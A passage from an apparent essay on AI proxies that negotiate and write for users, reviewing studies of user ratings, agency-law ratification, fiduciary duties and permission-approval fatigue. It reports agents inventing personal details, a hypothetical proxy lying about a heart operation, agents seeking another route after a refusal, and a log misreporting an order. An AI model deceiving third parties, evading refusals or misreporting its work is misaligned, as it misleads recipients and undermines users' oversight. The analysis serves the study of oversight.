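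The rankings don't show that people were indifferent either. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share who would rank Opus higher runs from about 42% to 76%, which ranges from a slight preference for Haiku's results to three times as many people preferring Opus's. With a sample of 28, the split would have to be at least 20 to 8 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if 70% of people preferred the Opus results, that would happen only about half the time.

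The fairness averages are also hard to interpret because opposite ratings can cancel out. A rating of 4 means that a deal was fair to both sides, but the average would also be 4 if half the deals scored 1 and half scored 7. If one end of the scale meant "unfair to the seller" and the other "unfair to the buyer", a Haiku seller who got too little would pull the average one way, and a Haiku buyer who paid too much would pull it the other way. The average could then stay the same even if people noticed both kinds of unfairness.

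People also cared about things other than price. One employee, Mark, told Claude that he was dealing with coworkers and that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". He might have been glad if his agent sold a lamp for $3 less than it could have. People ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, so someone might reasonably prefer the market in which her agent found a book she had been meaning to read. So the 11 people who ranked their Haiku results higher weren't necessarily wrong about their own interests.

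An agent can also get a good price for something its user doesn't need. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Everyone who ran or took part in the experiment worked for the company that makes both models. The participants had volunteered, most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Other people might be less enthusiastic about letting Claude spend their money. The company could also benefit from evidence that its more capable model gets better deals, though the finding that customers may not notice a bad agent is less favorable to it.

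The ratings mostly concerned what the agents had bought and sold. Employees could have read some of the conversations, but Anthropic doesn't say how many did. In one exchange they might have missed, two agents were arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and one explained a slow reply by saying that life had got busy with "moving into my new place". Anthropic describes such details as made up and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day out went ahead, and everyone involved could reasonably have given it the top rating, but that rating wouldn't show whether the agent's user minded a colleague being told about an imaginary move.

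### When people can watch their agents

People in another experiment seem to have seen much more of what their agents said. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind recruited 746 people in the United States to help decide how to divide budgets for AI policy. Each budget covered four priorities. Participants could divide the deepfake budget, for example, among detecting deepfakes, teaching people to spot them, punishing those who post them, and removing them from websites.

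Every participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one, she joined a discussion herself with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an AI agent interviewed her briefly and then represented her in a discussion with other agents. In both discussions, a separate AI system drafted the budget and revised it as the talk went on. In the remaining process, one AI system both interviewed her and drew up the budget.

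Participants rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when they left everything to the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking for oneself, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in perceived fairness between being represented and speaking for oneself wasn't statistically significant.

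The 68% figure depends on the measure of satisfaction. It matches a questionnaire on which being represented scored 0.26 standardized units above the single AI and speaking for oneself scored 0.38 above it (0.26 / 0.38 ≈ 68%). The corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.57 (58%) on the direct comparison out of 10, and 0.08 and 0.20 (40%) on the ratings people gave during the discussions. Participants preferred an agent to the single AI on every measure, but how much of the gap between the single AI and speaking for themselves it closed is less certain than the 68% figure suggests.

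Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't have said. When the researchers controlled for both judgments, the gap in satisfaction barely changed, so perceived misrepresentation doesn't seem to explain why some people preferred to speak for themselves.

So a user can think that her agent said the right things and still wish she had spoken. One participant said it felt like having "no agency in the discussion". This fits Phoebe's wish to be known through her own words. Some people may just have enjoyed taking part more. Either way, a provider can't assume that users will be as satisfied with an accurate proxy as with speaking for themselves.

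The appendices suggest that participants followed the discussion as it happened. The form after each round had a question about whether they liked the process so far and why, and the closing survey had one about whether their agent had said things they wouldn't say. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled," which would be hard to know from the final budget alone. Reading the discussion would have been easy, because each agent spoke only three times and the instructions called for messages of mostly 5 to 15 words.

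People could watch the agents they rated, so the average of 6.9 doesn't show how satisfied they would have been if the discussion had been hidden. These agents also had less freedom than many proxies. Under their instructions, they had to attribute views to the participant instead of speaking as her, and they could not accept or reject proposals on her behalf.

Ratings also need a baseline. In a separate test, Anthis and colleagues had AI agents represent simulated people in 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents. The simulated people then rated how well the resulting rules represented their perspective. They gave their own group's rules an average of 4.65 out of 5, and gave 3.97 to rules from another group, in which nobody had represented them. They also found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies and 69% of the other groups'. Real people might answer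 differently, but the 4.65 is less impressive because most of it would have been there without a representative.

Researchers can sometimes measure whether a user got what she wanted without asking her to rate anything. For the budgets, Anthis and colleagues compared each simulated person's preferred allocation with the one the group chose:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two allocations)

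If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90. In one set of 6,000 discussions, the similarity averaged about 75 for a person's own group and 69 for groups that had discussed the same topic without her, so the agents made a modest difference of about six points.

This measure avoids the problem of uninformed approval, but it covers only preferences about outcomes. The agents had more influence when the simulated people told them to be less cooperative. A user who saw only the final budget could be pleased with a result that her agent won by being more stubborn than she would like.

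### When people help to build the agent

Letting a user help design her proxy can make it more faithful. She can correct its description of her and test its answers before it speaks to anyone. But this might also lead her to trust it too much.

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tested agents meant to represent the preferences of 12 people in the United Kingdom about energy use at home. An AI system wrote a description of each person from a survey, and the person corrected it during an interview. Each person then answered questions about three imaginary situations and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell used the person's comments to update the description, and the agent answered again.

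Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new situations. Some agents took the same side as their user almost every time, while at least one hardly ever did. Yet 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences.

The agents' mistakes also followed a pattern. People sometimes chose neither side of an issue, but the agents never did. When asked about slowing electric car charging during shortages of renewable power, some agents supported the idea although their users opposed it, but none opposed it when their users supported it. The people who objected worried about needing their car urgently, while the agents talked about the benefits for the electricity grid. The agents' answers were also far more alike than the people's.

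A participant couldn't have noticed any of this, because she never saw the answers to the new questions or anyone else's agent. She had seen her own agent answer a few questions and improve when she corrected it. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several possible reasons for the overtrust. People tend to find general descriptions surprisingly accurate when they think they are about them, as with horoscopes. They may also think more highly of something they helped make.

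Sometimes people moved towards the agent's view. One participant supported making a discounted energy tariff depend on the time of day because it might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it could be for some households to change their habits. The participant decided that the agent had "very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have helped this person think more carefully or offered a more flattering version of their opinion. Either way, the participant's approval doesn't show that the agent predicted their answer.

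The study had only 12 participants and no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so it can't establish that helping to design an agent causes overtrust. Fell also notes that people's views on unfamiliar questions shift from one occasion to the next, so some of the disagreements may not have been the agents' fault.

Still, users of AI proxies could easily be in a similar position. Ana might review five sample replies about her bicycle, correct two, and then let the proxy answer everyone. If she later rates the proxy highly, she may mostly be rating the samples. Those samples were also unusually likely to be good, since she had fixed the bad ones herself.

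### An experiment on the effect of inspection

None of these studies can show how much users' ratings would change if they read the record. Anthropic's experiment comes close by accident. Employees could read the conversations in one of the two all-Opus markets and one of the two mixed markets, so the company could compare ratings of the readable markets with ratings of the other two. But the agents had different conversations in each market, so any difference in ratings might be due to what they said. Employees also chose whether to read anything.

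Comparing ordinary users who open the record with those who don't would have a similar problem. Someone who suspects that her proxy has embarrassed her is more likely to look. Her low rating might then reflect a worse conversation rather than the effect of reading it.

A better experiment would vary only what users see. Researchers would ask people what they wanted from a proxy, including anything it mustn't say, and then let the proxies carry out real negotiations for them. After all the conversations had ended, the researchers would randomly assign each user to see only the outcome, the outcome and a summary, or the outcome and the full record. Everyone would then answer the same questions about whether they approved and how satisfied they were. With enough people in each group, the conversations would be about equally good on average, so a large difference in ratings would have to come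 from what the users had seen.

Independent readers would also have to judge whether each conversation was acceptable, given what the user had asked for. They shouldn't know which group the user was in or how the user had rated the proxy. Their judgments would help provide real figures to replace the invented ones in the Bayesian example. If the real approval rates were close to 94% with a summary and 80% with the record, 100 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. But each group would have only about 20 unacceptable conversations, so measuring precisely how often users approved of those would take many more people.

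Reading a record might lower a user's rating even if nothing in it was objectionable. She might resent the time it took, or cringe at the proxy's jokes. Researchers could check for this by looking only at conversations that the independent readers found acceptable. If users who read the record still gave lower ratings than users who didn't, then either reading was unpleasant in itself or the users had objections they hadn't thought to mention beforehand.

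At the end, everyone could read their own record and answer the questions again. Someone who had approved based on a summary could then confirm or withdraw her approval. But she might stick to her original answer to seem consistent, so comparing the random groups would still be the better test.

The researchers would need a different experiment for recipients who had dealt with the proxy directly, because those recipients would already have read its messages. The researchers could instead vary whether they told recipients that the messages came from a proxy, and whether the person it spoke for had seen them.

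## Endorsing what was said after the fact

A five-star rating shows that a user approves of something about her proxy, but it doesn't show what she approves of. She may be pleased with the result, think the summary was fair, stand behind the words the proxy wrote in her name, or just be glad to have a proxy that writes for her.

### Four things to endorse

Joan lent her nephew Patrick $400 in the spring. She hates asking for money, so in September she tells her proxy to get it back. The next day she reads this summary: "Patrick will repay the $400 on Friday. He kept making excuses, so I told him you shouldn't have to chase family for money."

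Joan winces. She opens the record and finds the sentence just as it appeared in the summary, in a message that begins "Dear Patrick" and ends with her name. She would never have written that to him.

She is still glad to get the $400. She thinks the summary was good because it told her what she most needed to know. She plans to keep using the proxy for requests like this, since she would never make them otherwise. So she sincerely endorses the result, the summary and the policy of letting the proxy speak, even though she rejects the words it used.

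Joan's judgments are consistent because she judges each thing against a different alternative or standard. She compares the result with losing $400, the summary with the record, the proxy's words with what she would be willing to say to Patrick, and the policy with having to write to him herself. A policy also covers many conversations, so she can accept it while expecting to regret some of them. Someone else might like every word the proxy wrote and still decide that software shouldn't write to her nephew.

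If the summary had stopped after its opening sentence, Joan could still have endorsed the service, but she couldn't have endorsed words she hadn't seen. The participants in Project Deal who said they would pay for agents like theirs were likewise endorsing the general policy of using such agents. A company could cite them as evidence that people want proxies, but not as evidence that people stand behind what their proxies say.

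### Ratifying an act already done

A person can legally ratify, or accept afterward, what someone did in their name without permission. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, used the Restatement of Agency's definition, under which ratification gives the earlier act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority.

A principal who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts isn't bound, unless she "chose to ratify with awareness that such knowledge was lacking". Deborah DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, adds in *Ratification* that the principal must indicate which act she is accepting. An open-ended expression of approval doesn't count.

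She illustrates the need for specific consent with a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*. A lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the money. The court held that this didn't clearly follow, because nothing he signed indicated that accepting the money would ratify what the lawyer had done.

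Legally, a person can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, as her agent, and software isn't a legal agent. The rules are still a useful model for proxies. Suppose Ruth, whose proxy invented a heart operation, writes to her landlord, "Thanks, $1,650 is great." Under these rules, she hasn't ratified the lie, because she doesn't know about it.

If she learns about the lie and confirms the deal anyway, she can't separate the rent from the lie the way Joan separates the $400 from the sentence she dislikes. According to DeMott, most legal systems don't let a principal accept only the parts of a deal she likes. If an agent's misrepresentations led the other party to agree, a principal who ratifies the contract also takes on the legal consequences of those misrepresentations. This protects the landlord, who agreed to lower the rent because of what the proxy told him.

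DeMott also compares the power of ratification to a financial option. A principal who learns of an unauthorized deal can wait to see how prices move, look for a better offer, and then decide whether to be bound. American law reduces this advantage by letting the other party withdraw before the principal ratifies.

Users who judge a proxy's words afterwards also know how things turned out. Joan may come to think the sentence was just what Patrick needed to hear if he pays and jokes about it at Christmas, but find it unforgivable if he stops speaking to her. An endorsement she gives after learning the result may therefore reflect the result more than the words.

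### "I don't want to know, I accept it"

Some users would rather not find out what their proxies said. The exception for principals who go ahead knowing they lack the facts seems to let these users accept their proxies' statements anyway.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion gives two examples from the Restatement. In one, a principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old building but approves her agent's purchase without inspecting it, so she takes the risk that it will need expensive rewiring. In the other, a customer writes that it is increasing its order because of a new return policy and better products. The principal knows that neither exists but ratifies the contract anyway, so she takes the risk that her agent misled the customer.

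Ruth would be in a similar position if her landlord sent flowers and wished her a quick recovery. If she confirmed the new rent without asking what he meant, she couldn't fairly complain later that nobody had told her about the lie.

Without a warning like that, a principal doesn't take on the risk merely by failing to investigate. In *Kristensen*, a marketing company hired another firm to find customers, partly by text message, and the firm sent texts that broke the law. The contract required the firm to obey the law, and the court held that the company had no reason to suspect a violation, because advertising by text was commonplace. Similarly, a user who receives a bland summary of an ordinary sale hasn't knowingly accepted whatever the proxy said. It is less clear whether this is also true of a user who knows that proxies in general often make things up.

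Now suppose Ruth suspects that something is wrong and tells her proxy, "I don't want to know how you did it. I accept the deal." She has really accepted both the rent and the risk that comes with it. If the landlord discovers the lie, she can't escape responsibility by pointing out that she never read the message.

Ruth agreed to bear the consequences of the words, but she hasn't endorsed them as her own. Similarly, a principal who buys a chandelier accepts it with whatever wiring it has, but that doesn't mean she approves of the wiring. If Ruth later reads the message and is horrified, she isn't going back on anything she said.

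A user might say that she stands behind whatever her proxy said, as a manager might back an employee before hearing what he did. This can be sincere and may be admirable, but she is endorsing the proxy and her decision to trust it. She isn't expressing an opinion of the message itself, because she would have supported a gentle message and a cruel one equally.

The Ninth Circuit's own model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification* (2025), sets a stricter test than *Kristensen*. It requires a principal to make a "conscious and affirmative decision" with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". The looser rule suits deciding who bears a loss, but the stricter one is closer to what it takes to endorse words. A user can hardly meet the stricter test by questioning her proxy if, as Cheong and colleagues argue, AI agents can't reliably report what they have done.

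### What she would accept if she read it

A provider might argue that a user doesn't need to endorse her proxy's words as long as she would accept them if she read them. This appeal to hypothetical endorsement resembles informed-preference theories of what is good for a person, but here the question is whether the proxy respected her right to run her own life.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, examines a similar argument about consent. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but she would if she were awake, and this seems to help make the transfusion permissible.

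Enoch then imagines two other unconscious patients who would refuse treatment if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion, in Enoch's example, forbids transfusions, and the other is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the patient who fears needles, but he finds treating the Christian Scientist more troubling, though not clearly wrong. Her refusal would come from a commitment that is part of who she is, while the other patient may see his fear as something to overcome.

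Enoch concludes that a person's consent matters for two reasons. One is that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments, which he calls nonalienation. The other is that some decisions are theirs to make, which he calls sovereignty. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. A little salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, but once he insists, the decision is his, regardless of what he would have decided in other circumstances.

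Hypothetical consent can therefore respect a person's deep commitments, but it can't give her the final say. The same is true of a conversation she never sees but would like if she did. Suppose Joan's proxy had written, "No rush, but could you manage it by Friday?" and she never saw the message. It would have fitted the kind of aunt she wants to be, but she would have had no say over the words. She would have had a say only over whether to use a proxy at all, and even then only if her broad consent was sound.

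How much this matters depends partly on whether the user wanted to decide. Joan never asked to approve each message, so she may have lost little. Matt Robb expected Muse to ask him before it closed a sale, so he lost more.

Enoch's patients also show why it isn't enough to ask whether a user would accept the words if she read them. She might reject two messages when only one goes against a commitment she identifies with. Joan finds all requests for money mortifying, so she might have rejected even the gentle message. If she wishes she weren't so embarrassed, her reaction is like the fear of needles. Her objection to telling Patrick that she shouldn't have to chase family may go deeper, if she believes that relatives shouldn't shame each other.

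The obvious objection is that acceptance she would have given isn't acceptance, just as water that would have been there can't relieve thirst. Enoch himself puts the objection forcefully, adapting the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all.

Enoch replies that we should ask why we wanted the actual thing rather than a hypothetical one. We want water because it relieves thirst, and imaginary water doesn't. If we want Joan's acceptance because the decision belongs to her, hypothetical acceptance is equally useless. But if we want to know whether the proxy acted consistently with her commitments, what she would accept is relevant.

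Someone might also object that hypothetical acceptance doesn't itself make a message acceptable. If Joan would accept a message because it is kind, then its kindness is what makes it acceptable. Enoch answers that people can accept the same thing for many different reasons, and others can respect their decision without sharing those reasons. A doctor can respect the Christian Scientist's wishes without believing her doctrine. A proxy could likewise follow Joan's views about family debts whether or not they are sensible.

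This seems a good defense of hypothetical consent, but it doesn't turn hypothetical endorsement into actual endorsement. Endorsing words means taking them as one's own, which a person has to do herself. Ana would have been willing to apologize to the buyer, but that doesn't mean she did. With good evidence, a provider could say that Joan would endorse a message, but not that she endorses it.

Being asked can also matter in itself. Enoch discusses a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would happily lend you a book if you asked but would resent it if you took it without asking. Similarly, a user could be angry that her proxy sent messages without her approval, even if she would have approved every one. Enoch suggests that in such cases we might ask what an ideal adviser would recommend for her as she actually is.

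Providers would also need a way to find out what users would accept. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people aged 40 and over train an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. Across five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, participants agreed with the agent's decisions 86.7% of the time. The researchers cite evidence that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

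The result is promising for such a personal decision. But a coin toss would match about half of a person's yes-or-no answers, and 15 people is a small group. A proxy that writes to a nephew can go wrong in many more ways. It could be right that Joan wants her money back and still ask for it in words she would hate.

### Defending choices we never made

People can sincerely endorse things they rejected moments earlier, so Joan may not settle the matter by reading the record and deciding whether she stands behind it.

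In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

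People noticed the switch immediately only about 13% of the time. Including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed, they caught about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

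The effect also occurs with moral opinions, which are closer to the contents of a proxy's record than a low-stakes choice between easily confused faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave people a questionnaire on a clipboard. When they turned the page, a hidden strip of paper came away and reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. The researchers then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said they believed.

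Explaining an opinion can also make it last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their views had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further if they had been asked to give arguments for them. A provider that asks users what they liked about a message may therefore create some of the approval it is trying to measure.

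Unlike these participants, who believed the answers were their own, Joan knows that the proxy wrote the message. This might make her quicker to object, but she may not always remember who wrote what.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with ideas and write about them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. They were less accurate when they had used AI, especially when they had used it for only the idea or only the text.

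Many messages from proxies are mixed in this way, with the user supplying the aim and the proxy the words. The participants had also watched the chatbot work, which a proxy's user may not have done. If Joan rereads her messages to Patrick in a year, the proxy's sentence will appear under her name among sentences she typed. She might defend it just because she thinks she wrote it, or blame the proxy for something harsh that she wrote herself.

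If she does come to stand behind the sentence, her endorsement can be real even though she would have objected to it in September. People change their minds, and she can now answer to Patrick for it. But her approval today doesn't prove that the sentence was what she wanted when the proxy sent it, and she can be wrong about that.

This weakens the case for inspection to the extent that the case relies on users recognizing their own preferences. A user who has read the whole record and says "yes, that's what I wanted" could be mistaken, so even her informed approval is only evidence that the proxy represented her preferences. The studies don't show that she would do just as well without reading the record. Some participants caught the switches because they had something to look at, and a user who sees no record can't catch any errors in it.

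The experiments also made it unusually hard for people to remember their original answers, because the researchers had altered the answers that participants could have checked. A user can write down what she wants before the proxy starts, then compare the record of what it said with her note. If Joan had written "don't make him feel guilty" in September, she would find it much harder to persuade herself in October that she had wanted the proxy to be blunt. The note would help only with problems she had thought of in advance, but a friend who knows her well might spot others.

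### Watching without stepping in

Some proxies let users follow their work and stop it at any time. A user may not endorse everything she watches and doesn't stop.

*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, describes an investor whose AI agent has learned to trade as she would. She checks a dashboard that shows good results and never overrides the agent. Meanwhile, the agent has started taking advantage of less-informed traders in ways that could contribute to market manipulation. The paper classes this among the harms that users "implicitly endorse rather than consciously instruct".

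However, the paper's own argument gives reason to doubt that the investor endorsed anything of the kind. The more closely an agent's choices resemble a user's, the more they feel like her own, and people don't usually check everything they do for wrongdoing. Even when nothing is hidden from her, she may see a harmful trade as a clever move in her own strategy. The paper predicts that users of highly personalized agents will be slow to step in when the agents' behavior gets worse.

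If that prediction is right, users may rarely intervene either because the agent is doing well or because they have stopped judging it. Researchers would need to test this, for example by gradually making an agent's messages more aggressive and recording when users object. A user who sees only her returns on the dashboard has at most accepted those returns, not what the agent said to get them.

Agency law limits when silence counts as consent, for similar reasons. DeMott explains that a principal doesn't consent to what her agent did merely by staying silent, even if she knows all the material facts. Courts may infer consent if her past dealings with the other party would lead that party to take her silence as consent, or if she keeps the benefits of the deal. South African courts are stricter and infer consent only when her conduct has no other reasonable interpretation.

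Letting a message go out can still be a way of endorsing it. Suppose Joan's proxy shows her each message for ten seconds before sending it, and she knows that it will go out unless she presses "Stop". If she reads the sentence about chasing family, thinks "he deserves that" and lets the time run out, she has endorsed the words as clearly as if she had pressed "Send". If her phone is in her coat pocket, the provider's log will be the same, but she has endorsed at most the policy of letting the proxy write to Patrick.

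## Whether something less than the full record can be enough

Joan could read every message before it went out to make sure she agreed with it, but then she might as well write to Patrick herself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that when an AI system's work is hard to check, people either put less effort into checking it or spend longer checking than the task would have taken them. If users had to inspect everything their proxies said, many would gain nothing from having one.

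People also rely on lawyers, diplomats and mediators whose talks they never hear. Clients and governments can still find out what happened and make the final decision. A client can ask her lawyer for the file, and the lawyer needs her agreement to settle. A diplomat reports back to her government, and a treaty usually needs approval at home before it takes effect. Mediators are a better example of useful secrecy, because they often meet each side privately and promise not to repeat what they hear.

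### Comparing two secret limits

Suppose Ana will sell her bicycle for $200 or more, and a buyer will pay up to $230. Any price between those limits would suit them both. But if either knew the other's limit, they would hold out for that price, so both hide their limits and bluff. Ana might insist on $240, and the buyer might leave, even though they could have made a deal.

Their proxies could instead send both limits to a neutral program that reports only whether a deal is possible. Ana's minimum of $200 is below the buyer's maximum of $230, so the program reports "yes." Ana learns that the buyer would pay at least $200, which is all she needs to know to keep talking. If his maximum had been $180, the program would have reported "no," and neither would have learned how far apart they were.

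They still have to agree on a price, and some ways of choosing one reveal the limits. If the program picks the midpoint, (200 + 230) / 2 = $215, Ana can work out that the buyer's limit is 2 × 215 − 200 = $230. She would learn much less from a random price between the two limits. At $208, for example, she would know only that he was willing to pay at least $208. The midpoint rule also gives Ana a reason to exaggerate. If she claims her limit is $220, the price rises to $225, but she would lose the sale if the buyer's limit were $215 instead of $230.

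The program must also accept only one limit from each side. If Ana's proxy could keep trying different numbers, it could find a buyer's limit between $200 and $300 to the nearest dollar from seven yes-or-no answers.

A full record of this exchange would defeat its purpose, because anyone who read it would see both limits. But Ana can read everything her own proxy said without learning the buyer's limit. They both benefit when what each side confided is kept from the other, but that doesn't give a provider a reason to hide Ana's own side of the conversation from her.

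The program doesn't need to be a language model, which is an advantage because some of the models in Liu's tests revealed their user's limit in most negotiations. However, Ana can't tell from a "no" whether the program compared the numbers correctly, so someone she and the buyer both trust would have to be able to check the program.

### Why people trust a lawyer they can't hear

A client has several reasons to trust a lawyer whose negotiations she doesn't hear. He can lose his license, and she can sue him for malpractice. He must be loyal to her, and may not lie to the other side on her behalf. Other lawyers and judges will remember if he is dishonest. The client can also demand her file, so he has to expect that she may read it.

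AI proxies have few of these protections in 2026. They need no license, and a provider's terms may limit what a user can recover from the provider. Some products let users see what the proxy did, as Meta promises for Muse. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) lists whether an agent's history is stored and open to review as a design choice.

Reputation is an especially weak check on a proxy. A lawyer who lies damages his own reputation, but a recipient who thinks he is dealing with the user will blame her for what the proxy says. Usman gave Robb a bad rating, although Muse had written the messages. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a similar problem with how agents log in to other services. An agent usually presents its user's credentials, so the other party takes it for the user and can't tell when it exceeds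 its authority. The paper recommends giving agents credentials that identify the user, the company behind the agent and the limits of the task.

People trust web browsers, which are a kind of software agent, without reading what they send. *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (2026) points out that browsers represent their users to every site they visit. Standards bodies negotiate in public over what browsers let websites do, and a user who dislikes one browser can choose another. Every user gets the same terms, so nobody has to bargain with each website alone. AI agents have no comparable standards, so users have little assurance that an agent works for them.

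Even with such standards, a proxy would be harder to trust than a browser, because it is harder to write a standard for what Tess's proxy should say to her sister than for which data a website may read.

### Making providers fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King call for Congress to impose this duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, not on the software. They doubt that courts will create the duty under existing agency law, because under that law the principal is expected to control the agent directly.

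Companies would have at least four obligations. They would have to disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence an agent's decisions. They couldn't steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to other uses. And they would need the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

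Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone isn't enough because a user may never see the options her agent rejected. An AI travel agent could disclose its affiliation with the hotel it booked without telling her about a cheaper, better one. Lawsuits aren't enough either, since users can't see most breaches and would usually lose too little to sue over. They therefore also recommend requiring companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

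Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill with similar aims, the AI AGENT Act, on June 29, 2026. According to a summary quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, an agent with access to a user's most sensitive data must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that a user's authorization would have to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The draft covers agents that deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million US customers, so it could apply to a sale on Facebook Marketplace if it became law.

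Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that the plan requires agents to understand a consumer's interests and consumers to understand what agents do. She writes that these prerequisites are "not yet in place".

One objection to fiduciary duties is that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and financial companies manage both kinds of duty, and suggest starting with those industries. That would leave out most conversations in which a proxy speaks to a user's relatives or sells the user's furniture.

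It is also unclear how a company could be loyal to both sides of a negotiation. If Ana and the buyer both used Muse, Meta would owe loyalty to each of them, but every extra dollar for Ana would cost the buyer a dollar. Lawyers generally avoid this conflict by refusing to represent both sides. Meta could act more like a mediator, but then neither user would have their own representative.

A duty of loyalty also does little about mistakes that don't benefit the company. Meta gained nothing when Muse told Usman that Robb was at home. Ruth's proxy got her the lower rent she wanted by deceiving her landlord. Protecting the landlord would take a separate rule against lying to third parties, like the one that binds lawyers.

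The proposal addresses a real conflict of interest that users can't detect, but somebody would still have to look at what proxies say to find out whether companies were meeting their obligations.

### How carefully people check

The fourth obligation would have companies ask for consent before high-stakes actions. That helps only if users read what they are approving.

The best figures come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. This could be reasonable, since most of the requests were probably harmless. To test how carefully people look, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and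 about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, because it published the results to explain why it was making the checker the default in place of the requests. The testers also weren't risking their own files, but even if people were twice as careful with their own work, they would still approve nearly three-quarters of the dangerous commands.

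According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, much as Robb chose "Allow Always". Users were more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposed. People may pay more attention when asked about something larger, although they can also reject a plan because it is unhelpful rather than unsafe.

Frequent approval therefore isn't good evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. It also describes how agents look for another way to do what the user has just refused. If Joan rejected the sentence about chasing family for money, her proxy might try telling Patrick how hurt she was, so she would need a way to reject the whole approach.

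People don't usually read everything afterwards either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at the researchers' own company, and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Ruth's lower rent would have reassured her much as passing tests reassured those developers, even though the proxy had lied to get it.

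Reading carefully doesn't guarantee that people will notice a mistake. In the first of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used an agent that could browse the web. One of them believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, but the cart contained only two. In a later study, a new display helped another 12 people find errors faster without making them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right.

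A faithful record of a conversation avoids the problem with the food order because it contains the words themselves instead of the agent's description of them. People may also read a message to their sister more carefully than they read a line of code. But these studies make it hard to assume that users will catch objectionable messages just because they can read them.

### Asking only about risky messages

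If users stop paying attention when a proxy asks too often, it might help for the proxy to ask less. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* tested this in a 2025 experiment with 450 people. Participants gave the researchers real personal information, including facts they didn't want the others in the group discussion to know. Some then had to approve every message their agent wrote, and others could only watch. For a third group, a separate AI model checked each message and asked for approval only if the message seemed to reveal something sensitive.

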